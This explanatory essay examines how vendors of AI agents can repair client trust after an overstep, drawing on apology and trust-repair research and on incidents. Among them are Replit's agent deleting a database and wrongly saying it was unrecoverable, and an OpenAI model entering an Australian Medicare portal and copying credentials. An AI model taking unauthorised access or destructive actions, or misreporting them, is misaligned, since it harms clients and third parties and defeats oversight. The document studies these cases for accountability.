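These games are very different from work in a client's database. The agents had two possible moves and no permissions to exceed, and the penalty points had no effect after the game. In a business, any compensation would come from the vendor, because the agent has no money of its own. The results are a reason to doubt that an agent's apology predicts better behavior, but they don't measure how often a coding agent deletes something again after apologizing.

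Vendors could check their own logs to see whether agents repeat an overstep less often after apologising than after reporting it without an apology. Until somebody publishes such figures, the most useful part of an agent's apology is its account of the facts, which a client has to check against the record. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his deleted data. A client that gave up at that point would have lost data it could have recovered.

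### Should the vendor's staff apologise instead?

In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the human guide's explanation repaired trust no better than the robot's. But both guides were on-screen characters that said very little, and each was answering for its own failure. A vendor's employee would be answering for software that the vendor chose to sell, so the result may not apply.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes a study in which participants read that chocolate bars from a fictitious manufacturer had made people ill after an employee tampered with them. They then read a press release attributed to either a human spokesperson, Chris Smith, or an AI. The release contained information, sympathy or an apology. Participants found the human more credible. The AI had done nothing wrong in this story, so the study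 did not test how people respond when a machine apologises for its own act.

Some evidence also suggests that people judge the person who presents an AI's work more than the AI itself. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) examined human advisers who worked with an AI that caught and corrected errors. The changes were mainly in people's trust in the human adviser, and the AI gained no trust even when it had visibly fixed the mistake. If clients react similarly, the booking firm may blame the engineer or account manager who recommended the agent for the deletion. An apology from that person would then address the damaged relationship. But the study varied how well the adviser performed, and a vendor's account manager may have had nothing to do with the agent's error.

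The stronger reason for a human apology is that an authorised employee can accept responsibility for the company and commit it to a change in the product. An employee can also say whether staff had seen the safeguard fail before, which the client needs to know and the agent usually has no way of knowing. The client also has reason to take the employee's word more seriously, because a false statement by an employee would count against the vendor's integrity much more clearly than one by its software.

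Some of that advantage could disappear if the employee lets a language model write the message. Glikson and Asscher point out in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* that an apology may seem less authentic to people who know the sender used AI tools. A vendor whose faulty update has hit hundreds of clients will be tempted to use them. A short message from a named engineer who has read the client's logs may work better than a long, polished apology written by AI, although no experiment cited here compared the two with business clients.

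The agent can still help in the first few minutes by stopping work and reporting which commands it ran, so that the client can start a recovery before the vendor's office opens. A plain report would do this just as well as an apology, without suggesting that somebody had taken responsibility. A person could then apologise once the main facts were clear. None of these experiments tested an agent's report followed by a person's apology.

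### Why the results conflict

Results differ partly because the experiments compared apologies with different responses. An apology looks effective compared with an obviously false denial, but much less effective compared with silence. Pareek and colleagues' results include both comparisons, so headlines based on each would contradict one another.

The machines also performed differently after apologising. Pareek's AI became accurate again immediately, which gave people a reason to believe the apology, whereas the warehouse robot picked more wrong boxes. An apology may work less well when another failure follows it than when good work does, even if people react identically at first.

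The researchers also measured different things and called them all trust. A participant could retaliate against Echo and later give it an average rating, or think well of a guide again without wanting to take it on another mission. OwnYourAI's summary reports that people who were more confident in an adviser relied on it more, so attitudes and behaviour are connected. The Dortmund result shows, however, that two repairs can produce equal trust but unequal use.

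Nearly all the human participants in these studies were individuals with little to lose, a limitation that matters more for vendors than the disagreements between the studies. Pareek's volunteers received $4 for about 15 minutes of work, Echo's opponents lost 15 seconds of a game, and the people who judged Alice's chatbot had no problem of their own to solve. None of the participants lost a customer's records or had to decide whether to renew a contract.

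A company also makes that decision differently. At the booking firm, one person may read the agent's apology and another sign the renewal. The engineer who reads the apology may never mention it to the manager who signs, and the clinics will see neither the apology nor the logs. The manager has to consider what switching vendors would cost and whether the agent could do the same thing again.

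## What must a vendor do besides apologise?

An apology gives the booking firm's manager little reason to think the agent won't delete the database again. The vendor can also offer a substantive remedy, one that costs the vendor something or limits what it can do in future.

### Paying a price and accepting limits

Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) studied two substantive remedies in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*. Penance means that the offender accepts a loss, for instance by compensating the victim. Regulation means that the offender accepts rules or monitoring that limit its later conduct. The booking firm's vendor would do penance by refunding a year's fees, and would accept regulation by removing the agent's power to delete live databases.

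The researchers ran four experiments with participants in the United States and Singapore. Two used a game in which a virtual partner suddenly kept all the money the two players had earned together, according to *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a University of Southern California press release. The other two used a fictional chief executive who, like the one in Ferrin and colleagues' study, broke his promise to share in a pay cut.

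Both remedies, like apologies, could restore trust to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance. In an earlier conference version, Dirks and colleagues called perceived repentance the "singular" belief behind the effect of both remedies. This is odd for regulation, because a rule that makes a breach harder to repeat should reassure people even if the offender isn't sorry. Repentance may have mattered because the partner and the chief executive in the stories had both chosen to take the money, so participants had reason to ask whether they had changed. If the booking firm thinks nobody chose to delete its database, it may care less about the vendor's remorse than about whether the new lock works, though the experiments didn't test such a case.

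According to the press release, preventive measures and promises of money sometimes repaired trust less than a convincing apology did, and measures such as regulation were effective when combined with a believable apology. People also learned more from signs of repentance after a competence violation than after an integrity violation.

A remedy should mean more if the offender volunteers it. Peter Kim, one of the researchers, thought Anthony Weiner's resignation from Congress over a sexting scandal would not restore trust, because Weiner had plainly been forced into it.

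Bayes' rule shows why, again with invented rates. Suppose the booking firm sees a 50% chance that its vendor cares about preventing another deletion and a 50% chance that it only wants to keep the account. A vendor that cares offers an outside inspection unprompted 60% of the time, and one that doesn't care does so 20% of the time. An unprompted offer would then raise the firm's belief that the vendor cares to 75%. If a court ordered the inspection, both kinds of vendor would comply and the belief would stay at 50%, although the inspectors might still find the fault. A client that sends its vendor a list of demands on the first day may get better protection, but it loses the chance to see what the vendor would have offered.

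### How far money goes

Compensation is the most obvious form of penance. In *Is Trust for Sale?* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2015), 141 Americans read about a Person A who cost Person B $100 through lack of skill or dishonesty. Person A then paid back either nothing, $100 or $150. The table shows how much participants trusted Person A on a seven-point scale, excluding 14 who failed the check questions.

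| Cause of the loss | Paid nothing | Paid $100 | Paid $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | 2.95 | 5.03 | 5.42 |
| Dishonesty | 1.37 | 1.93 | 1.84 |

When the breach of trust came from a lack of skill, full repayment raised trust by about two points, and an extra $50 on top had no reliable effect. When it came from dishonesty, none of the payments made a reliable difference.

A second experiment measured a choice instead of an opinion. At Ghent University, 137 students watched a player solve number puzzles, first for the player's own earnings and then for a partner's. The partner ended up €3 short, and the player blamed poor skill. In one version this was true, and the player had done badly in the first round too. In the other it was a lie, and the player had solved every puzzle in the first round. The students then chose which of the two they would rather work with on an unrelated task.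 Compensation made them more willing to choose the unskilled player, but not the liar.

The participants in both experiments were onlookers, and the victim had lost a sum that the offender could repay exactly. Haesevoets and colleagues expect compensation to work less well when the loss isn't financial. The booking firm can put a price on its engineers' overtime, but hardly on the clinics' annoyance. Neither experiment tested partial repayment, which is what a client gets when its loss exceeds the vendor's liability cap and the vendor pays only up to the cap.

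Compensation and apology may also have different effects. In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) studied responses to acts of prejudice, a very different setting from software contracts. They concluded that apology and reparation both matter, but that reparation is particularly important to how well people receive the response.

### From the first day to the last check

A company has more to repair than one person does, because several of its departments may have contributed to the failure. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) proposes four stages: an immediate response, a diagnosis, reforms and an evaluation. The paper is about employees' trust in their own employer, and it draws on earlier research and case studies and does not test the stages. They still apply fairly well to a vendor whose agent has deleted a client's records.

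In the first stage, the vendor would acknowledge the deletion, express regret, announce an investigation and fix any dangers it already knows about. It might suspend the agent's access to live databases for all its clients the same day. Gillespie and Dietz would have the vendor wait until the investigation had established the causes before apologising fully and accepting responsibility. That seems too cautious when the agent's command is already in the log, since the accountant experiment suggests that apologising early for a mistake does little harm.

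The second stage matters because the first explanation is often too narrow. After the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery, early accounts blamed individual employees, but the official investigation found inadequate maintenance, unclear responsibilities and a lack of training. A vendor would make the same error if it blamed the model's mistake and never asked why the model could reach live records.

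Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015), in *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions*, describe six mechanisms of repair, the first of which is this search for an agreed explanation, or sense-making. They warn that a company may dismiss a few prominent people and leave the real cause in place. A vendor could do much the same by replacing its language model but leaving the agent with a password to everything. *How companies can restore trust after CEO misconduct*, a press release about an experiment with 87 people, advises that a company that keeps a disgraced chief executive must emphasise the executive's repentance. A model can't repent in any way a client could rely on, so a vendor that keeps its old model would have to show that the agent now has less power to do harm.

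The other five mechanisms belong mostly to the third stage, reform:

- The relational approach settles the moral account through apology, punishment and compensation. A British water company that had manipulated data paid its customers £10.6 million and replaced its senior managers and board. The vendor could pay for the rebuilding of the database. A payment that a rich company barely notices may do little, however.
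- Formal control limits what people can do. The vendor could restrict the agent's commands and also forbid its own staff to release a new version until it has passed a deletion test.
- Ethical culture affects whether staff follow such rules. Cycling had banned doping long before the Lance Armstrong scandal, but riders went on doping. At the vendor, an engineer would need to be able to delay a release without harming her career. The client can seldom see whether this is so.
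- Transparency lets outsiders judge for themselves. The vendor could publish its test results, though clients would still have to trust it not to leave out the bad ones.
- Transference borrows trust from somebody who has it. Siemens, after its bribery scandal, appointed a co-founder of the anti-corruption group Transparency International as an adviser. A respected security firm might do this for the vendor, or might refuse for fear of damaging its own name.

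In the last stage, the vendor checks whether the reforms worked. This is easier with an agent than with employees, because the vendor can give the agent the same clean-up job a thousand times in a copy of the booking firm's system and count how often it oversteps. The client can then repeat the test.

Both works conclude that no single measure is enough. Gillespie and Dietz add that the measures must be consistent, because one contradictory signal can undermine the rest. For example, if a vendor added an approval step for deletions and then advertised how easily customers could switch it off, it would waste much of the effort.

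### Repair between buyers and suppliers

The few studies of trust repair between businesses mostly agree that substantive remedies help, but none of them involved an AI agent. Kaufmann, Esslinger and Carter (2018), in *Toward Relationship Resilience*, tested penance and regulation in a role-playing experiment about a joint project in which the buyer broke its supplier's trust. Both remedies helped to repair trust, and effective repair could turn an adversarial relationship between the firms into a collaborative one. The breach did more damage when the firms worked together closely but their representatives were hostile to each other. The booking firm, by contrast, is the buyer that suffered the breach, and it has much less power over its vendor than a large manufacturer has over a supplier.

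*A study of relationship repair in a business-to-business context*, from the University of Alabama, used scenarios in which a supplier needed forgiveness after a once-strong relationship had suffered. Of the three causes, opportunism by the supplier did the most damage, followed by poor service and then the arrival of a better alternative. The supplier could respond with compensation, investment in the relationship, a show of accountability, assurances or changes to its organisation.

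These efforts improved the relationship by making buyers feel fairly treated, both in what they received and in how the supplier handled the matter. The efforts differed in how much they contributed to each kind of fairness. For the booking firm, a refund would mainly affect the fairness of the outcome, while having a named engineer go through the logs with the client would mainly affect that of the process and take the vendor only a few hours.

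A failed attempt to repair trust can damage it further. Wu (2019), in *The Dynamics of Inter-Organisational Trust Violation and Repair*, followed four relationships in the Taiwanese electronics industry over two years and conducted 59 interviews with buyers and suppliers. Ineffective repair attempts generally damaged trust in the other firm's competence first, then gradually damaged trust in its goodwill. When repair succeeded, trust in the firm's goodwill recovered before trust in its competence.

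The Bayesian example suggested that belief in competence should recover faster than belief in honesty. But goodwill is broader than honesty, and in Wu's cases failed repairs seem to have damaged it more than any lie did. A supplier can also show willingness in a week, but may need months of good deliveries to show skill. If the same is true of agent vendors, a client may believe its vendor is trying hard long before it lets the agent back into the live database.

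Some relationships may be beyond repair. *Measures for dealing with competence and integrity violations of interorganizational trust* (Janowicz-Panjaitan and Krishnan, 2009) presents a theoretical model of when legal measures help, when other measures do, and when leaving is the only option. In the model, the answer depends on whether the breach was one of competence or integrity, how severe and frequent it was, whether it happened among executives or the staff who do the daily work, and how much the partners depend on each other.

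When an agent deletes a client's data, the problem arises at the working level, and changing the agent's permissions might settle it there. Better permissions don't address a false statement about the safeguards by the vendor's chief executive, because they don't make the chief executive more truthful. The booking firm would have most reason to leave if such statements kept coming and it could easily replace the vendor. Janowicz-Panjaitan and Krishnan also consider how partners can preserve a relationship without repairing the trust. A client could do this by keeping the agent but confining it to test data.

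### Matching the remedy to the cause

Narrower permissions are the right remedy when an agent could reach something it didn't need. The booking firm's agent needed only the test copy. Replit applied this kind of remedy when it separated development databases from live ones. The client can check the separation in minutes by trying to open the live database with the agent's password.

When an agent's job requires the power to delete, the vendor can make it wait for a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. Requiring approval for every action would be impractical. If an agent issues 2,000 commands a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, checking them all takes more than five and a half hours, and the reviewer will stop reading them. If only ten of the commands are irreversible, checking those takes less than two minutes. Sorting the commands by the harm they can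 do also shows the client that the vendor has thought about how the product fails.

Separate backups greatly reduce the damage from an overstep, though they don't prevent it. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion in one job out of 1,000, the reviewer misses one attempt in ten, and restoring the backup fails one time in 20. The client would lose its data for good in one job out of 200,000. This figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as its database, so one command removed both.

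None of these measures helps when the agent has misreported what it did. In that case, the client needs a log that it can read and the agent can't alter. With such a log, Jason Lemkin could have checked the agent's account of what had happened to his data. The log also makes it riskier for the vendor to lie about a future incident, so an offer of full access to it is some evidence that the vendor doesn't intend to lie.

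An outside investigation is the most direct remedy when a client suspects the vendor of dishonesty. Logs can't show what the vendor's staff knew beforehand, but an investigator with access to their test reports and messages might find out. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an investigation can also deepen a crisis by uncovering something worse. A vendor that accepts this risk gives the client a better reason to believe it than one that investigates itself. The client should still ask who chose the investigator, what the investigator was allowed to see and whether the vendor could edit the report.

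Who controls a safeguard also matters. Bachmann and colleagues describe research by Spicer and Okhmatovskiy on Russian bank deposits, in which state ownership of a bank helped restore trust beyond what state regulation did. Depositors thought rules were more likely to change than ownership. Similarly, a vendor can reverse a setting in its next release, but it can't expand the access granted by a password the client issues or delete a backup the client keeps with another company.

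### Do controls restore trust or replace it?

Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, argue that formal rules and contracts address doubts about whether someone can do a task reliably, but not doubts about their values. They illustrate this with how organisations responded to employees with HIV/AIDS. If they are right, an approval step may reassure the booking firm about the agent but not about a vendor that lied.

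Gillespie and Dietz predict nearly the opposite. They expect controls to help more after an integrity violation than after a competence violation, because people discount a dishonest party's good behaviour and find a constraint more convincing. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate trust from safety. After a lie, a client may insist on controls because it no longer believes the vendor, and those controls may make it safe enough to continue. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, though, the client needs trust only for what the controls don't cover. It could rely on the controls for years and still not believe the vendor's next incident report.

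Another objection is that controls signal distrust and so provoke resentment. Siemens's strict new rules helped to win back outsiders, but they reduced employees' motivation and made it harder for them to deal flexibly with customers. An AI agent won't resent having its access restricted. The vendor's staff might resent a client that audits everything they do, but this seems a minor drawback after an agent has deleted a database.

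Contract terms may need more delicate handling. In *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) studied 102 disputes between buyers and suppliers from the files of one Western European law firm. They read 2,293 messages between the parties, counting a refusal to reply as a message, and measured trust as the share of messages that expressed it. In 29 disputes, the parties showed they intended to keep working together.

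The researchers distinguished two kinds of clause. Control clauses covered confidentiality, the use of secret information after the contract ended, termination and lawsuits. Coordination clauses required regular written reports and prompt written notice of any departure from the agreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, each extra control clause was associated with 0.05 less trust in the other side's goodwill and 0.06 more trust in its competence. Each extra coordination clause was associated with 0.16 more trust in competence and had no reliable association with trust in goodwill. Parties were more likely to want to continue the relationship if they had more coordination clauses, and less likely if they had more control clauses.

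An earlier study of the software supplier Softstar, which Malhotra and Lumineau cite, suggests how coordination clauses help. Softstar's client was frustrated that apparently small changes took so long. A later contract described how the whole product fitted together, so the client could see what a late change involved instead of blaming the delay on incompetence. An agent's vendor could similarly agree to list every system the agent can reach, report the agent's refused and approved actions each month, and promptly tell the client about any overstep.

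The study can't show that adding such clauses after a breach would restore trust. About 95% of the clauses had been in the contracts from the start, and firms that write cooperative contracts may get along better anyway. The study's control clauses also don't resemble a limit on an agent's password. A right to inspect records is closer to reading an agent's logs, but the main analysis left it out because earlier researchers had counted it as coordination and the legal experts whom Malhotra and Lumineau consulted disagreed.

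Technical limits have a different drawback because they hide evidence of how the agent would behave without them. Malhotra and Lumineau cite an argument that people under a very strict contract credit the contract, not their partner, when things go well. Similarly, if the agent can't open the live database, the client can't tell from a year without deletions what the agent would do with a password that gave it wider access. The vendor can recover some of this evidence by recording every attempt that the limits block. If the agent tried to open the live database 12 times in the month after the repair and never in the following six months, on similar work, the client would have some reason to widen its access a little. If the attempts continued, the client would know that only the password's restrictions were protecting its records.

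## How do the timing and manner of disclosure affect trust?

A client will notice a deleted database on its own, but it may never notice that an agent read files it should not have read unless the vendor discloses it. In 2026 OpenAI reported an overstep of this second kind to the Australian government, which complained as much about the report as about the overstep.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model should have used published statistics, but it had trouble finding them and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces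 much of the company's later explanation.

The agent gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance system. It ran commands there, copied internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote some files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

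Services Australia was not OpenAI's client. Some government bodies had signed small contracts with OpenAI in 2025, but nobody had hired the company to work in the portal. So there was no contract for this work to set a deadline for reporting problems, and no account manager to call. The injured party could also summon the company before parliament, which a firm of thirty people can't do. The case is still useful because the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about who knew what and when.

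### Eighty-four days

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the Medicare breach to 18 June. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) starts early on 19 June because it uses Australian time. OpenAI's security team found the breach while searching through billions of old training and test runs, a review OpenAI began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the date Albanese gave.

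For about 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its model had done. That counts against its monitoring, and so its competence. For at least the other 29 days, it knew and did not tell the agency.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI gave notice in a five-paragraph email signed "Best". The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security reports from the public. OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence.

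Services Australia was slow as well. Its staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began verifying the report on Monday, confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, and then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company offered them.

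Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it by then, but if he did, not mentioning it is harder to excuse than addressing an email badly.

Albanese made the breach public at a press conference in New York on 23 September. The released messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. "It took the company way too long to inform the government," Albanese said.

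### The apology and the inquiry

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, Australian time, and named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed. "We also should have handled our response better," it wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), the company contacted Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September.

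The institute therefore heard a day after Albanese's press conference. OpenAI explained that the activity there had looked like ordinary public access and so fell below its thresholds for disclosure. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI did not say in the post what those thresholds were. An agency that OpenAI hasn't warned can't tell whether nothing happened or whether OpenAI judged an incident too minor to report.

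The company also promised technical support for the affected agencies, and credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund for Australian governments and businesses. It said it would set up a taskforce of outside Australian experts to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. It had already cut its research environments off from the live internet and given them stored copies of web pages instead.

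That last measure deals most directly with the cause, although outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of it. If the credits pay for OpenAI's own tools, they are a smaller concession than they sound, because the tools cost the company less than their list price. The public offers also came after the prime minister had exposed the breach. They would have been better evidence of the company's intentions if the email of 10 September had included them.

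On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney by apologising again. He said OpenAI had waited to speak to the agencies because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had since learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Altman had declined to attend. Pearlman thought Kwon was senior enough to show that the company was serious, but not well known enough to win over the public.

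Kwon also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cases in which its agents had acted in unintended ways, and it was spending over US$500,000 a day looking for more incidents.

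### What the delay cost OpenAI

The government's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" but describes its engagement since then as constructive. It also concedes that the government's own procedures, which work for malicious attacks, were not built to recognise an incident like this one. In early advice sent to Albanese on 12 October, the separate inquiry recommended requiring AI companies to undergo independent safety checks and placing outside experts inside the leading ones, Xinhua reports in *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

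On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and another concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes notes in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) that none of this creates a duty yet. The government was also examining whether the breach had broken the law, but the published accounts report no finding or penalty. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

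The same accounts mention no cancelled contract and don't show how far public opinion moved. Pearlman cites a survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but the pollsters ran it in August, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach. Measuring the change would require repeating the survey, and the result would also reflect the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents.

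The review's recommendations include working with OpenAI's taskforce, exploring staff exchanges with AI companies and encouraging those companies to do research in Australia. This could mean that the apology restored trust, or it could be what Mayer and colleagues call cooperation without trust, since Australia wants the investment and has few comparable companies to choose from. The wish for legally enforceable reporting fits cooperation without trust a little better, because a government that expected prompt and full reports would have less need to compel them.

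### How silence becomes evidence

If a vendor stays silent about an overstep, what began as a competence violation can become an integrity violation. The model entered the portal without anyone at OpenAI choosing that, but someone there chose, or at least allowed, the 29 days of silence. In Tomlinson and Mayer's account, a controllable cause damages trust more than an uncontrollable one.

Bayes' rule shows how the damage builds up from week to week. Suppose the booking firm is 90% sure that its vendor is honest, and the vendor's agent has quietly read records it shouldn't have. Suppose also that an honest vendor that knows about this has a 50% chance of reporting it in any given week, because it may still be checking the facts, while a dishonest one has a 10% chance. These two rates are invented for illustration.

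The firm starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vendor is honest. In any given week, an honest vendor has a 50% chance of not reporting and a dishonest one has a 90% chance, so each silent week multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. After four silent weeks, the odds are about 0.86 to 1. A report in the fifth week multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5.

| How the firm finds out | Belief that the vendor is honest |
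|---|---|
| The vendor reports in the first week | 98% |
| The vendor reports in the fifth week | 81% |
| Somebody else reveals it after four silent weeks | 46% |

A late report is thus much better than none, though it still leaves the firm less confident in the vendor than it was at the start. The calculation assumes that outsiders are equally likely to expose honest and dishonest vendors, but the real rates are unknown. A client that expects vendors to report within a day would also judge a four-week delay far more harshly.

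The firm can make this calculation only after it learns when the vendor found out. The weeks before the vendor found out are a failure to notice, which may be serious but isn't a lie. A client that receives a late report should therefore ask for the date of discovery as well as the date of the event, and for evidence of the discovery date, such as the first internal ticket. If the vendor won't give that date, the client is free to assume that the vendor knew from the beginning.

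### Is it better to wait for the facts?

Kwon's reason for waiting has some merit. A vendor that reports too early may get the facts wrong, and the client may later mistake the error for a lie. An early report may also alarm the client unnecessarily.

The government's early account of the Medicare breach was also open to question. After Albanese's press conference, journalists at The Record studied archived copies of the portal and suggested that some of what he had described might be the portal's normal behaviour. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told them it was unclear whether the incident counted as a hack at all. The Record's analysis came before OpenAI's fuller statement and doesn't address everything in it. As of early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders couldn't settle the matter.

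But waiting didn't make OpenAI's account accurate. In its email of 10 September, written at least 29 days after the discovery, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its apology 19 days later, it said the model had retrieved some. Further investigation may explain the change. But an organisation that knows an intruder has taken its credentials will change them, and the email gave the agency a reason not to hurry.

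"We found no evidence" can mean that investigators looked everywhere or have barely started. If OpenAI had sent a notice in mid-August saying it hadn't yet checked for credentials, that notice would have been more useful than the September email, though less complete.

The delay can also leave the client unable to restore its data. Suppose the booking firm's host keeps backups for 14 days and an agent silently changes the times of 300 appointments. If the vendor discovers this the next day but spends 29 days identifying the changed records before telling the firm, the last clean backup will have expired. A brief warning on the day of discovery would have let the firm save a copy, even if the vendor had wrongly estimated that the agent changed only 40 records.

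WorkOS handled this better in the case of the escaped research agent, publishing an early bulletin and a fuller one four days later. Readers who know an account is provisional are less likely to treat a correction as proof of dishonesty. But the vendor has to mark which facts it has confirmed and say when it will report again. Failing to publish a promised update is another breach of trust, and an avoidable one.

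Vendors need some threshold for immediate disclosure, because reporting every doubtful action immediately would overwhelm the client's engineers. OpenAI's threshold was a problem because the agencies hadn't agreed to it and didn't know what it was. A client and a vendor can agree in advance that the vendor will report any access to customer records the same day, but can leave blocked commands for the monthly log.

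### Anthropic's three days

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, and on 24 July it found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These organisations were also third parties, not clients that had let an agent in.

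| | OpenAI and Services Australia | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Company finds the incident | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Affected organisation hears | 10 September | 27 July |
| Time between the two | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| Public hears | 23 September, from the prime minister | 30 July, from Anthropic |

At the Sydney hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said it would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as implied criticism of OpenAI. The July dates support him.

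Anthropic disclosed quickly, before it knew the full extent of the problem. Its search had missed a fourth incident, which it disclosed later. The three organisations it had already identified were still better off hearing in July than waiting until it found the fourth. The omission is mostly a reason to doubt how thoroughly Anthropic searched, which is a matter of competence.

Anthropic also agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do. An outside investigation matters more after an incomplete first report, because a company that has missed one case is less credible when it says there are no others.

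Nobody seems to have measured whether Anthropic lost less trust than OpenAI, and the cases differ in ways that have little to do with timing. Anthropic didn't name the organisations it had affected, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, so none of them became the centre of a public dispute. OpenAI's model had entered a website connected with a health system that most Australians use. OpenAI had a huge number of old runs to search, which may help to explain why it found the breach so late, but not why it took another month to report it by email.

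### Where the notice goes

OpenAI had some justification for choosing that inbox. Security researchers normally report website flaws to such an address because technical staff read it. But those researchers are usually strangers offering help, while OpenAI was reporting what its own model had done on the agency's server. It also described the problem to the agency as a "security vulnerability", which directs attention to the agency's mistakes.

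A reader could see this as an attempt to play down the matter. It could equally be the habit of a security team that writes such emails every week, and the email did state that an OpenAI model was involved. The choice of channel delayed the news. The email reached people who could test a server but had no reason to brief a minister, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI should have made sure it went through all the right channels.

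A vendor with a contract would find it harder to defend a message like this, because it knows who signed the agreement and which engineer uses the agent. If the booking firm's vendor reported an overstep only through its general support system, the firm might reasonably wonder whether the vendor hoped nobody would read it. The client also has a part to play, since a report sent to a named contact will go unread if she has left the company and nobody checks her mail.

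### Does it pay to speak first?

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when somebody reveals damaging information about themselves before an opponent can. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) found that such information hurt a party less with mock jurors when its own side raised it first. *Stealing Thunder* (Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) applied the idea to organisations in a crisis and found that people considered an organisation more credible when it broke the news itself than when another party did.

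Albanese disclosed the incident publicly before OpenAI did. OpenAI had told the agency before anyone else could, but it seems to have received little credit for that. The experiments on stealing thunder don't quite cover this situation. They mainly vary who speaks first, whereas the Australian complaint was about how long OpenAI had known. Participants also respond to a short account of an invented case, without years of past or future dealings to consider.

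A more awkward limitation is that the bad news always comes out in these experiments, so they can show that confessing is better than being exposed, but not that it is better than never being found out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a client's trust falls by one unit after a confession and by two after an exposure. A vendor that cares only about its reputation would then gain by confessing only if it thought the chance of exposure was above one half. By Kwon's own account, Services Australia might never have noticed, so the chance for a single quiet overstep could be well below half.

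A vendor with thousands of clients would be unwise to count on oversteps staying hidden, even if any one client is unlikely to discover what an agent did. If 100 organisations each have an independent 5% chance of discovering an overstep in their systems, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. That discovery would then prompt all the others to search their logs. Outsiders may notice too. In May and June, there were attempts to probe several public websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked these attempts to agents it believed were OpenAI's.

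Mandatory reporting would make silence even riskier for vendors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it. Clients would learn of more oversteps, although a compulsory report, like a court-ordered inspection, would reveal less about the vendor's character than a voluntary one. Even without such a law, the booking firm could ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to notify two named people within, say, 48 hours of discovering an overstep, with the date of discovery in the first line of the notice.

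## When does a client stay with the vendor?

If the booking firm renews its subscription after the deletion, that shows only that the firm preferred staying to leaving, though the vendor will probably conclude that it has regained the firm's trust.

A client may stay because its engineers have built their routines around the agent and switching would disrupt their work too much. It may also think that rival agents, some of which run on the same language model, are just as likely to delete something. Or it may be willing to rely on the vendor again, and Mayer and colleagues would call only this last reason trust.

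### Telling trust from a lack of options

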